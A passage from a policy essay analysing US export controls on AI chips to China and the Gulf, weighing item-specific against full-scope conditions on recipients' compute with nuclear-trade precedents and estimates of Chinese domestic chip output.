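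US law can apply to a chip that contains nothing American and has never been in the United States. The foreign direct product rules place a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of certain American software or technology, or of a plant whose essential equipment is American (Mondaq, *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*). This is the legal basis for the technology scope, which matters because chip factories in many countries use American tools.

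The November rule uses this jurisdiction to control what foreign chip factories make for their customers. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips, and it has fewer ways to show otherwise if the designer lacks American approval. A new licence requirement depends on who designed the chip and applies wherever the chip is sent. Designers based in Israel, for example, cannot obtain one of the two accepted kinds of status. An Israeli company without the other might need a US licence before a Taiwanese factory could send it the advanced chips it designed, even if no American company had sold anything to either.

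These controls help prevent Chinese companies from having their own designs made abroad. Chips made inside China are a harder case, which BIS addressed in May 2025 guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. BIS presumes that these chips were designed or made with American technology, which brings them under US jurisdiction, and that the companies involved needed a licence and did not get one. A general prohibition in the regulations then bars others from dealing in the chips because of that presumed violation.

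Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) describes the guidance as a ban on using, selling, financing or servicing these Ascend chips, for Americans and foreigners alike. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes it more cautiously, as a warning that use "risks violating" the regulations. On either reading, the United States asserts authority over chips that a Chinese company designed for Chinese customers, which makes this the clearest case of a US rule covering chips the country did not export.

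BIS's presumption about Huawei's chips resembles the 1978 nuclear technology clause, under which suppliers presumed that a second plant of the same type was a copy of the one they had sold. But nuclear recipients accepted that presumption in exchange for a plant, and they could operate the copy under safeguards. Huawei's customers have not agreed to BIS's presumption, and BIS offers no inspection regime that would let them keep using the chips.

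The guidance also has not stopped Chinese companies from using Huawei's chips at scale, as the sites in Inner Mongolia show. It probably matters more outside China, where a bank or cloud company may not want to endanger its dealings with American suppliers. It would also have no legal basis for any chip that Huawei managed to make without American technology.

At the same time, BIS issued a policy statement on training AI models. Under it, a foreign company that trains a model for a Chinese firm could be placed on the US trade blacklist if the model might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This comes closer to regulating AI development than the hardware rules do, but it applies because of who wants the model and what they might use it for. It does not address a Chinese company that trains a dangerous civilian model for itself on its own chips.

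### Chinese equipment in the Gulf

The Gulf states want American chips and have no large chip industry of their own, so the United States can ask buyers there to do without Chinese hardware. The best-known case is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. Its chief executive said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its access to American technology. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, press reports said that a security arrangement negotiated with the US government included removing Chinese equipment from G42's operations.

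Those reports are credible for G42, but they don't establish a general rule for Gulf buyers. The reported commitment came from one company and was part of an investment deal, not a published export regulation. It also covered Chinese equipment broadly, which may have meant network hardware and servers more than AI chips.

The later Gulf deals were larger. In May 2025 the White House announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi and said the Emirates would align its national security rules more closely with American ones, including protections against diversion. It also said the Emirates would fund data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. It said both would have to meet strict security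 and reporting requirements but gave few details. None of these public terms sets rules for all AI development in either country.

If a company promises to give up Chinese chips and every AI chip it uses is American, item-specific conditions on American chips cover all its compute. The same could be true of a whole country that had no other source of chips. Washington could hardly expect Chinese buyers as a group to make this promise, because China has Huawei as a supplier.

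### The rules by scope

No US rule, whether current, draft or rescinded, is full-scope. The rules that reach beyond the exported chip mainly cover access and diversion: who may obtain or rent chips, where the chips may go, and who may receive model weights. Some apply only when a customer trains models for a restricted company. None requires a recipient country to license large training runs, test models for dangerous abilities or report all its compute.

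| Rule or term | Status in December 2026 | Scope | Treatment of non-American chips | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 rule, January 2026 | In force | Chip, with model terms for cloud services | Neither bound nor counted | Sales volume, users, transfer of weights |
| Section 744.24, November 2026 | In force | Chip | May count towards the threshold | Remote access through foreign data centres |
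| Older control on chips "for an entity" | In force, with a broader reading by BIS | Chip | May count towards the 50% share | Purchase and main use by restricted companies |
| Licences for five countries | In force | Chip | Neither bound nor counted | Diversion |
| Licences for the United Arab Emirates | In force, with preapproved companies exempt | Chip | Neither bound nor counted | Which companies receive chips |
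| Foreign direct product and chip-factory rules | In force | Technology | Bound if made with certain American technology | Who may obtain the chips |
| Ascend guidance, May 2025 | Guidance | Technology | Bound, on a presumption about how they were made | Sale, finance, servicing and use |
| Company shares in the AI Diffusion Rule | Never enforced, now rescinded | Company | Apparently counted, and limited by location | Where companies keep their compute |
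| G42's reported undertaking, 2024 | Full terms not public | Company | Removed | Chinese equipment in G42's operations |

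## The case for covering domestically produced compute

The H200 rule applies to the chips a Chinese company imports but not to the Chinese-made chips it uses alongside them. There are three main arguments for covering both. First, a recipient can do restricted work on its domestic chips. Second, imported chips can take over other work, which frees the domestic chips for restricted work. Third, under narrow terms, a state that refuses wider rules gets the same goods as a state that accepts them.

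### Restricted work on domestic chips

The parallel-programme argument runs as follows:

1. The supplier wants to prevent some kind of AI development anywhere in the recipient state, such as a very large training run without safety tests.
2. The recipient has enough domestic compute to do it.
3. An item-specific condition does not bind domestic compute.
4. The recipient can therefore do the restricted work without breaking the condition.

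Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta is the nuclear example. For a supplier with the broad aim described in the first premise, the main question is how much domestic compute the recipient has.

It needs less than one might think. Suppose a developer gets 40% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed in practice. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Belfield uses, would then take about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

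10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000

### How much compute China makes

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the chips available to Chinese companies by where they came from.

| Origin | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
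| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.345 million |
| Rental of chips in other countries | 1.026 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

By the median estimates, chips from Chinese companies provide about a third of total compute and half of the compute inside China. If the other medians are right, the share inside China could range from 38% to 55%. The domestic stock is about 30 times what the 100-day run would need.

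Smuggled chips are another problem for item-specific conditions. American law still applies to them, but whoever holds them has made no promise to the supplier and is unlikely to admit inspectors. A full-scope commitment by the Chinese government would cover them along with everything else.

A companion analysis by ChinaTalk starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do and also arrives at 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second total assumes that 20% of all Chinese AI chips are in use at any moment. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. A reader of the first article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million for chips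 inside China.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) finds that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the main source of Chinese companies' computing power, and that these companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of the year. Both findings exclude smuggled and rented chips.

Huawei's production is also growing. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. These chips would have the combined processing power of 880,000 H100s, enough to nearly double ChinaTalk's figure for domestic compute in a single year. That would equal less than 4% of the compute that Nvidia sells in 2026, or 6% at the high end of Epoch's range. The comparison with Nvidia matters for a race to build the largest models, but much less for a supplier that wants to prevent any run of 10²⁶ operations.

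Sales figures support the same conclusion, though they count chips of very different speeds as equal. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan) cites figures from the research firm IDC showing that buyers in China received 2.008 million AI chips in the first half of 2026. Nvidia had 34% of these sales and Huawei 28%, while the next four Chinese companies had a combined 19%. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips, so it would need to ship more than 900,000 in the second half to reach Epoch's estimate.

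Forecasts vary more. TrendForce, another research firm, predicted in December that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's high-end market in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*). Other analysts expect domestic chips to supply 90% of the market (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). TrendForce later forecast that Chinese shipments of high-end AI chips would grow by 83% in 2026, to 5 million (Global Times, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). IDC expects growth of 19%, but the two firms probably don't count the same chips.

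### Memory and fabrication

Huawei can get more processors than it can equip with good memory. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. Epoch breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by where the memory comes from:

- 750,000 chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can make;
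- 430,000 use foreign HBM from a stockpile or from smugglers;
- 240,000 use Chinese HBM;
- 80,000 of the newest type use smuggled HBM.

A third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile of that memory to run out this year. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make chips equivalent to about 1 million H100s a year by 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output.

Even the figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT, the country's largest DRAM maker, was reportedly still doing early runs of one type of HBM. Huawei designs its own HBM but does not say who makes it.

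Fabrication limits the quality of Huawei's processors more than their number. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC gave all this capacity to Huawei's AI chips, it could make tens of millions of processor dies a year. But US controls keep the most advanced manufacturing machines out of China, so SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer can. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of an H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022.

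Analysts disagree about packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished chip. Epoch regards it as a Chinese strength, while TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes China's access to advanced packaging as severely constrained.

Huawei's output in 2030 is very uncertain. Epoch calculates that in an optimistic case, where Chinese memory factories expand quickly, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, which is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output but still far less than Nvidia's.

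### Whether domestic chips can train large models

The best objection to the parallel-programme argument is that these totals count nominal compute, which developers may not be able to use fully. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that in 2025 the domestic chip supply was split among many developers and had a high defect rate, which made large-scale training much harder, though not impossible.

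Huawei's chips also perform worse in use than their specifications suggest. DeepSeek researchers found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. ChinaTalk counts each 910C as about 77% of an H100, so if the researchers' figure is right, its total overstates that part of the stock by more than a quarter. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is a chip with slower memory, designed for the stage when a model processes the user's prompt, so a stock of these chips is less useful for training than its total suggests.

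These problems raise the cost of a parallel programme, but probably not by enough to rule one out. If domestic chips deliver only half of what an H100-equivalent should, the run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 59,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or 6 to 7% of China's domestic stock. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia alone has about 81,000. Meituan says it trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also finds that Chinese developers have started to train some models on domestic chips. DeepSeek's failure with R2 shows that one company could not train on them at the time, which is weak evidence of a permanent limit.

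### Belfield's judgement of 2024

Belfield accepted that export restrictions give countries a reason to build their own chip supply chains. He thought this mattered little in practice because self-sufficiency was "years if not decades away". Two years later, his timeline still looks right for matching Nvidia, which Epoch thinks Huawei is unlikely to do by 2030.

He also seems right about how hard it is to do without foreign parts. Besides the imported memory, a teardown of the 910C found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei had bought about $500 million of them through a shell company, in breach of US controls. Much of China's "domestic" compute was therefore designed in China but not made there. Huawei cannot easily repeat that purchase.

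But to run a parallel programme, a country needs only enough chips for the work that the supplier wants to prevent, not self-sufficiency or anything close to Nvidia's output. When Belfield wrote, nobody had carried out a run of 10²⁶ operations. On paper, the Inner Mongolia site could now finish one in about 36 days. His judgement was a fair forecast of the chip industry, but it gives a supplier little reason to exempt domestic chips from a condition on runs of that size.

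A supplier who worries only about frontier models could reasonably concentrate on imports for the rest of the decade. Belfield thinks developers may be able to carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, using tens of millions of H100-equivalents, and the Inner Mongolia site would need almost 200 years for that. But the cost of training is falling, so a few years after a danger first appears in a frontier model, much smaller sites will be able to train models that pose the same danger.

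### Substitution

Under the parallel-programme argument, an item-specific condition fails to stop restricted work that the recipient was able to do anyway. The substitution argument goes further, because it makes the supplier's own sale a cause of that work:

1. Without imports, the recipient would use some of its domestic chips for ordinary civilian work.
2. Imported chips can take over that work.
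3. The recipient then uses the domestic chips for restricted work.
4. An item-specific condition does not bind those domestic chips.
5. The sale therefore adds to the restricted work, even if the recipient keeps every promise it made about the imports.

A hypothetical state has 20,000 H100-equivalents of its own, but its hospitals, banks and shops could use 60,000. It imports 80,000 on the condition that nobody uses them for a large training run without the supplier's approval. Before the sale, all 20,000 domestic chips do civilian work, and 40,000 H100-equivalents of civilian demand go unmet. After the sale, 60,000 of the imports meet all the civilian demand and 20,000 are left over. The state could then use all its domestic chips for training. Inspections of the imported chips would not reveal this, because those chips would be doing the civilian work that the licence describes.

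In 100 days at 40% of full speed, the domestic chips could perform this many operations:

20,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵

That is more than three times the 2 × 10²⁵ operations that Belfield gives for GPT-4, and over 20 times what DeepSeek needed for V3. It is below Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but the state could reach the threshold by training for 146 days, or for half as long with 8-bit numbers.

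This depends on what the state would have done without the imports. If its government prioritized training above all else, it would have used all 20,000 of its chips for training and left hospitals and banks with none. The imports would then greatly improve civilian services without adding any compute to the uncovered run.

| The state's priority without imports | Domestic chips in training before the sale | Domestic chips in training after the sale | Chips freed by the imports |
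|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian work first | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Some of each | 5,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Training first | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

The number of domestic chips freed also depends on the size of the sale. If the state always puts civilian work first, the first 40,000 imported chips free none, because they go to unmet civilian demand. Each of the next 20,000 frees one domestic chip from civilian work. The last 20,000 free none, because all the domestic chips have already been freed.

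The hardest objection to the argument is that a supplier cannot observe what a recipient would have done without the sale. Imports also free the fewest chips for training in the states that worry suppliers most, because a government set on building a dangerous model would put training first anyway. Imports still help such a government, because without them it can train only by denying compute to its hospitals and banks, which it may not be willing or able to do for long.

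### Estimates for Indian uranium

Four physicists studied the same effect when the United States proposed to resume nuclear trade with India. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) estimated how much weapons material India could make under its plan to separate military and civilian facilities. It examined how far a uranium shortage held India back, and how much more weapons-grade plutonium India's uninspected heavy-water power reactors could make once imports eased the shortage. In slides on the same work, *The India-US Nuclear Deal* (Belfer Center), one of the four wrote that, at most, India might be able to use all its domestically mined uranium for military purposes, because it could import fuel for its civilian reactors.

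A rough calculation shows why extra uranium could matter so much. To get weapons-grade plutonium, the operator of a heavy-water reactor has to remove the fuel after about a seventh of its normal time, before less suitable kinds of plutonium build up. A small power reactor that uses 30 tonnes of uranium a year for electricity would then need about 210 tonnes. Each tonne would contain about 0.9 kg of plutonium, giving about 190 kg a year, enough for more than 20 bombs at 8 kg each. Replacing 200 tonnes of its own uranium with imports would let a country short of uranium spare the extra 180 tonnes.

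These are estimates of what India could do if it chose to. India would obtain the extra plutonium only if uranium supply were what limited its production, it refueled the reactor seven times as often, and it had enough reprocessing capacity for the additional spent fuel.

Supporters of the deal disputed the assumption about uranium. They said India had plenty of ore and was short of uranium mainly because it had been slow to open mines and mills. They also argued that India wanted a modest arsenal and would have given its weapons programme priority for domestic uranium with or without a deal. Imports would then mainly fuel power stations, as in the compute example when the state puts training first.

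Mian and colleagues also estimated how much weapons plutonium India could get from the fast breeder reactor it was building and would keep outside safeguards. That plutonium is better evidence for the parallel-programme argument, because India could run the breeder whether or not anyone sold it uranium.

Uranium is an imperfect comparison for compute. Natural uranium is the same wherever it comes from, while chips differ in memory and software, so an imported chip may be a poor replacement for a domestic one. But uranium used in a power station is no longer available for anything else, whereas a chip can serve bank customers during the day and train a model at night. A government could therefore shift compute between civilian and restricted work much faster than it could shift uranium.

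### Substitution in China

Chinese companies now tend to use Nvidia chips for training where they can get them, and domestic chips for running models. ChinaTalk's second analysis says training needs the best chips available in China, such as Nvidia's H800 and smuggled chips from its later Blackwell generation. As long as this pattern holds, a new shipment of good Nvidia chips would mostly add to training on imported chips, which an item-specific condition can cover.

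But the companies settled into this pattern when the terms of sale did not restrict what they trained. If a supplier banned large unapproved training runs on its chips, a company that wanted such a run would have a reason to train on Huawei's chips and move its existing models to Nvidia's. Switching would take time and engineering effort, which provides some protection, though it is hard to say how much.

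Exported chips that are good at running models make it easier to free domestic chips for other work. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the US tightened its rules in 2023. It has about 15% of the H200's processing power but a lot of memory bandwidth, so it is poor for training models but very good for answering users. China bought about 1.5 million of them. An H20 can take over civilian work from a domestic chip that is better suited to training, so selling it may be risky even though a supplier that looks only at what the H20 itself can do would consider it fairly safe.

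ChinaTalk's second analysis estimates that China needs about 431,000 H100-equivalents to run its models and has about 128,000 set aside for training. If imported chips ran all the models and every chip this freed could be used for training, the training pool would be more than four times as large. Both conditions are unrealistic, so this is an upper limit.

The analysis also contains a point against substitution. If only a fifth of China's chips are in use at any moment, a company may have spare compute for a training run without imports. Not all of the idle chips are available, because many are in transit, in unfinished clusters, or in reserve. Still, imports can free domestic chips only if the recipient is short of working compute.

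### Fairness between recipients

The fairness argument concerns how a supplier treats different buyers:

1. Rules on all AI development cost something to the state that adopts them.
2. Under item-specific conditions, a state that refuses such rules can buy the same chips on the same terms as a state that accepts them.
3. A supplier that wants states to adopt such rules should not leave them worse off for doing so.
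4. The supplier should therefore require the rules of every buyer.

Suppose two neighbouring states each import 80,000 H100-equivalents. One requires a two-month approval process for every large training run, whoever made the chips, and the other requires no approval. A developer could save two months by moving to the second state, and the first would lose business because of a safety rule that benefits both. Belfield thinks governments with strict rules would not tolerate such a "compute haven", which he compares to a tax haven, and would see no reason to sell it advanced chips.

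The exemption for India drew a similar complaint because it weakened the reward for joining the NPT. Writing for CSIS, a Washington research centre, Robert Einhorn objected in 2006 that the proposed deal gave India the uranium it badly needed and left it free to expand its production of weapons material. He described what the United States got in return as "for the most part, speculative".

The Indian case also exposes a gap in the argument as it applies to chips. In 1992, suppliers could say that they owed something to NPT members, who had already made their promises. No comparable group of states has accepted rules on all AI development in return for chips. Developers that use more compute for training face stricter requirements under the EU's AI Act, and no American export rule rewards the EU for this. But the EU adopted the law for its own reasons, so it can hardly claim that Washington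 has broken a bargain.

A supplier could also remove the unequal treatment by asking neither of the neighbouring states for national rules, and the strict one might then drop its own. To justify a full-scope condition, the supplier therefore needs some other reason to think the rules are worth having, probably the parallel-programme argument.

Recipients can also make a fairness argument against the supplier. Belfield expects critics to call his agreement arrogant, and he thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent limits on their access to chips. Their complaint would be hard to answer if the supplier had not adopted the same rules at home. For now, fairness seems the weakest of the three arguments, but it would become much stronger if a group of states, including the suppliers, had accepted common rules while others could buy the same chips without following them.

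### Importers without a chip industry

Most countries that import AI chips have no domestic chipmaker comparable to Huawei. Epoch's data on who owns the world's leading AI chips covers chips from four American companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) and one Chinese company, Huawei. Domestic output is probably close to zero in the Gulf states and in most other countries that buy American chips.

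In a country with few domestically produced chips, item-specific and full-scope conditions cover almost the same compute. If a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents, all imported under American licences with the same terms, both conditions cover all of them. If it also buys 5,000 from Huawei, the item-specific condition still covers about 95% of the total. The state has few domestic chips that it could use for a parallel programme or that imports could free for other work, so neither possibility gives the supplier much reason to ask for a full-scope condition.

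The remaining differences between the two conditions are in how they treat chips that the state bought before the terms existed, smuggled chips, and compute that its companies rent elsewhere. Chinese exports could add to these, but Huawei will have few chips to spare while it cannot meet demand at home. If the state built a chip factory in ten years, a full-scope agreement would already cover its output, whereas under an item-specific one the supplier would have to negotiate again with a state that needed its chips less. A government with no domestic chips gives up little by accepting full scope today, so a supplier that expects to want full scope later has a reason to ask for it now.

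Equal coverage does not determine what the terms require. The published terms for the Gulf companies would not prevent a dangerous training run even if they covered every chip in the region.

A few American allies fall in between. Belfield notes that the companies essential to making AI chips are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, make much of the world's HBM. South Korea could probably build up domestic compute much faster than Saudi Arabia, so a full-scope condition might come to matter there. But the United States would struggle to impose one, because Nvidia needs South Korean memory for the chips that Washington would threaten to withhold.

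## The case for binding only exported chips, and possible compromises

South Korea could resist a full-scope condition because Nvidia needs its memory chips. Most importers have no comparable leverage, but any of them can refuse a sale. The first of the five main arguments for conditions that bind only the exported chips starts from this ability to refuse.

### Leverage

1. A full-scope condition imposes costs on all of the recipient's AI work, but the recipient gets only the chips on offer in return.
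2. Those chips are worth only what they add to the recipient's next-best option, such as domestic chips or a rival supplier's.
3. A recipient will refuse any condition that costs it more than that.
4. If it refuses, the supplier has no conditions in that country at all.
5. The supplier should therefore limit its demands to the chips it sells.

Suppose a state can import 100,000 chips, and domestic chips that do the same work would cost $10,000 more apiece. Importing then saves it $1 billion. If national rules on AI would cost its companies $3 billion, the state will refuse them, though it might accept inspections of the imported chips that cost $200 million. If a rival supplier then offers similar chips for only $1,000 more than the first supplier charges, the first supplier's deal saves the state only $100 million, and it will refuse the inspections too.

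Nuclear suppliers also had to deal with buyers who could go elsewhere. In 1978 Britain decided to control exports of inverters, electrical devices that Pakistan wanted for its centrifuges. Stewart describes how British officials, knowing that Pakistan could buy inverters from other countries, approached five that they believed made them and six more that might be able to. American companies, by contrast, have few foreign rivals in the best AI chips, and a Chinese buyer's main alternative is a Chinese chip.

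The argument is weakest in assuming that the supplier would rather sell on narrow terms than not sell. In 1992 the nuclear suppliers decided not to sell reactors to any country that kept its weapons plants closed to inspectors, even though they did not expect India to open its plants. A chip supplier that fears what a recipient would do with more compute may also prefer not to sell.

A supplier can also offer more, such as larger quantities or newer chips, but it has to withhold them until the recipient accepts the terms. In November 2026 President Trump suggested that Washington might let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, after newer models had overtaken them, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A buyer that expects better chips later has less reason to accept strict terms now.

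### How China responded to conditional sales

In mid-2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, the weaker chip it had designed for China. On 31 July China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company over concerns that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely (Fortune, 2025). Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) mentioned calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, but Beijing effectively halted H20 sales around the same time.

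No US export rule required tracking or remote shutdown. The regulator objected either to a feature that Nvidia said did not exist or to one that lawmakers had only proposed.

The H200 met similar resistance. By January 2026, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). In the week that Washington published its conditions, Chinese customs told agents that the chips could not enter the country. Officials also told companies to buy them only if necessary. They had considered requiring H200 buyers to buy a set percentage of Chinese chips as well, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*.

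Washington later cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but they held back after guidance from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the Chinese government feared hidden vulnerabilities because every chip had to pass through US territory for Washington to collect its 25% charge. Here an actual term of sale led to the security complaint.

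H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July, even though Washington had licensed more buyers, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). Beijing then began to let in small numbers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent in August. China required each company to keep most of its American allowance, reportedly up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

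Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October made up about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At $27,000 apiece, that would be at most about 89,000 H200s. Chinese companies had ordered more than 20 times that number.

All of Washington's conditions on the H200 were item-specific, but Beijing still blocked most of the trade. Item-specific terms therefore don't guarantee a sale to a government that wants to reduce its dependence on the supplier. The episode is weaker evidence about full-scope terms, because Washington never proposed any.

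Chinese companies wanted the chips much more than their government did. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that in late October sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that after the US restricted rented chips in November, Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Only the Chinese government can agree to a full-scope condition, and the US has less leverage over it than over the companies.

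Nvidia's other products may also weaken Washington's leverage. CNA reports that three Chinese companies ordered more than 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US limits, for a total of over $35 billion. If these cards come with fewer conditions than the H200, they compete with it just as a rival supplier's chips would.

One choice by Beijing helps the case for item-specific conditions. In July, officials reportedly told companies they could get permission to buy some H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese chips for running models. If companies follow this guidance, conditions on the H200s will cover some of the work that worries suppliers most.

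### Self-sufficiency

The second argument looks further ahead:

1. Under a full-scope condition, a recipient that wants imports must accept foreign terms on its own chips.
2. It can escape those terms only by doing without imports.
3. It therefore has a stronger reason to invest in domestic chips.
4. Once it has enough of them, it can leave the agreement, and the supplier loses its conditions on everything.

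Some of this has happened in nuclear trade, where Pakistan learned to make its own reactor fuel, but it did so because Canada had cut off the supply. A condition cuts off supply, as a ban would, only if the recipient refuses it.

A ban helps domestic chipmakers by removing their best competitor, so companies that need chips have to buy local ones even if they are worse. An accepted condition helps them less because Nvidia's chips stay on the market, and domestic firms gain only the customers who find the terms too burdensome.

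Most of the evidence concerns bans. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* notes that Chinese firms worked harder on their own chips after the first American controls in 2022. Officials in Washington reportedly concluded that bans were speeding up this work, and that selling the H200 might slow it while newer chips remained unavailable. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, similarly suggests that a complete cutoff could speed up the replacement of American chips, whereas limits on quantity and performance could keep foreign competitors behind for a long time.

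It is hard to tell how much of China's progress the bans caused. China created a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, and has supported the industry through every change in American policy since. The Decoder reports that China has also told companies building chip factories to show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, with a long-term goal of 100%. Naura, the largest Chinese maker of such equipment, increased its revenue by 30% in the first half of 2025. American controls on equipment probably helped Naura, but the Chinese government's support did too.

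*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that when the US government restricted sales to particular Chinese customers, American suppliers became more likely to drop other Chinese customers too. That leaves room for Chinese competitors to grow, but the study did not estimate how many more chips they made as a result.

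None of this evidence isolates the effect of a condition. The H200 case comes closest, but Beijing restricted the chip before Chinese buyers had much experience with the terms. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US treasury secretary blaming the "paucity of orders" on China's effort to build its own chips. If he is right, H200 orders were low mainly because of China's industrial policy rather than the terms of sale.

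The argument also omits an incentive that item-specific conditions create. If import terms bind only imported chips, a company that wants to do a forbidden training run can buy 30,000 domestic chips and use those instead, so each domestic chip has extra value as a way around the condition. A full-scope condition removes that extra value because it covers domestic chips too. Full scope therefore gives a state more reason to build an industry large enough to replace all its imports, but less reason to build a small one. The weaker incentive to build a small industry probably matters more for countries that are decades from replacing Nvidia, and the stronger incentive to replace all imports matters more for China.

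### Military and commercial secrets

The third argument is about what inspectors would see:

1. A supplier can rely on a condition only if it can check compliance.
2. The access it needs for this also reveals military and commercial secrets.
3. A recipient will accept the access only if it can safely reveal those secrets.
4. A full-scope condition extends the checks to the recipient's most sensitive sites.
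5. For some recipients, any access that would satisfy the supplier would therefore be too dangerous to grant.

Coe and Vaynman (2020) develop the theory behind this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Two rivals could often save money by limiting their weapons, but each needs to know that the other is complying. The information that proves compliance may also help a rival plan an attack, or reveal that the inspected state is weaker than the rival had thought. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely reveal enough to prove compliance. Coe and Vaynman find that this problem obstructed arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

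A wider scope makes agreement harder for both sides. If a condition covers only imported chips, the recipient can put them in a building where it does nothing secret, and the supplier needs to see only that building. Under a full-scope condition, the supplier also needs to know about the army's data centre, which the recipient has the most reason to keep outsiders out of.

Companies also have secrets to protect. In March 2026 the US government withdrew a draft rule that would have required many buyers to get approval before applying for a licence. Fudan University's analysis of the rule predicts that these buyers would have had to disclose what a data centre was for, who rented it and even the architecture of the models. It calls this one-way transparency and warns that other countries would come to see such data centres as American "enclaves" on their own soil.

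Those objections, like the complaint about the H20, concerned rules on American chips. The draft rule would have required a lot of information despite its narrow scope, while a yearly declaration of all the country's AI chips would reveal much less about each site. A supplier that can impose terms only on its own chips may also be tempted to build tracking or remote shutdown into them, which the Chinese regulator said it feared. The recipient's own regulator can enforce a national rule without any foreign device in the chips. The supplier would then have to trust that regulator, so neither scope avoids Coe and Vaynman's problem.

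### Reciprocity

The fourth argument is that suppliers have no standing to ask for full scope:

1. A full-scope condition tells the recipient how to govern AI that the supplier had no part in.
2. The supplier does not accept the same rules itself.
3. The recipient will then suspect that the rules exist to hold it back.
4. It is likely to refuse them, or to accept them and enforce them badly.
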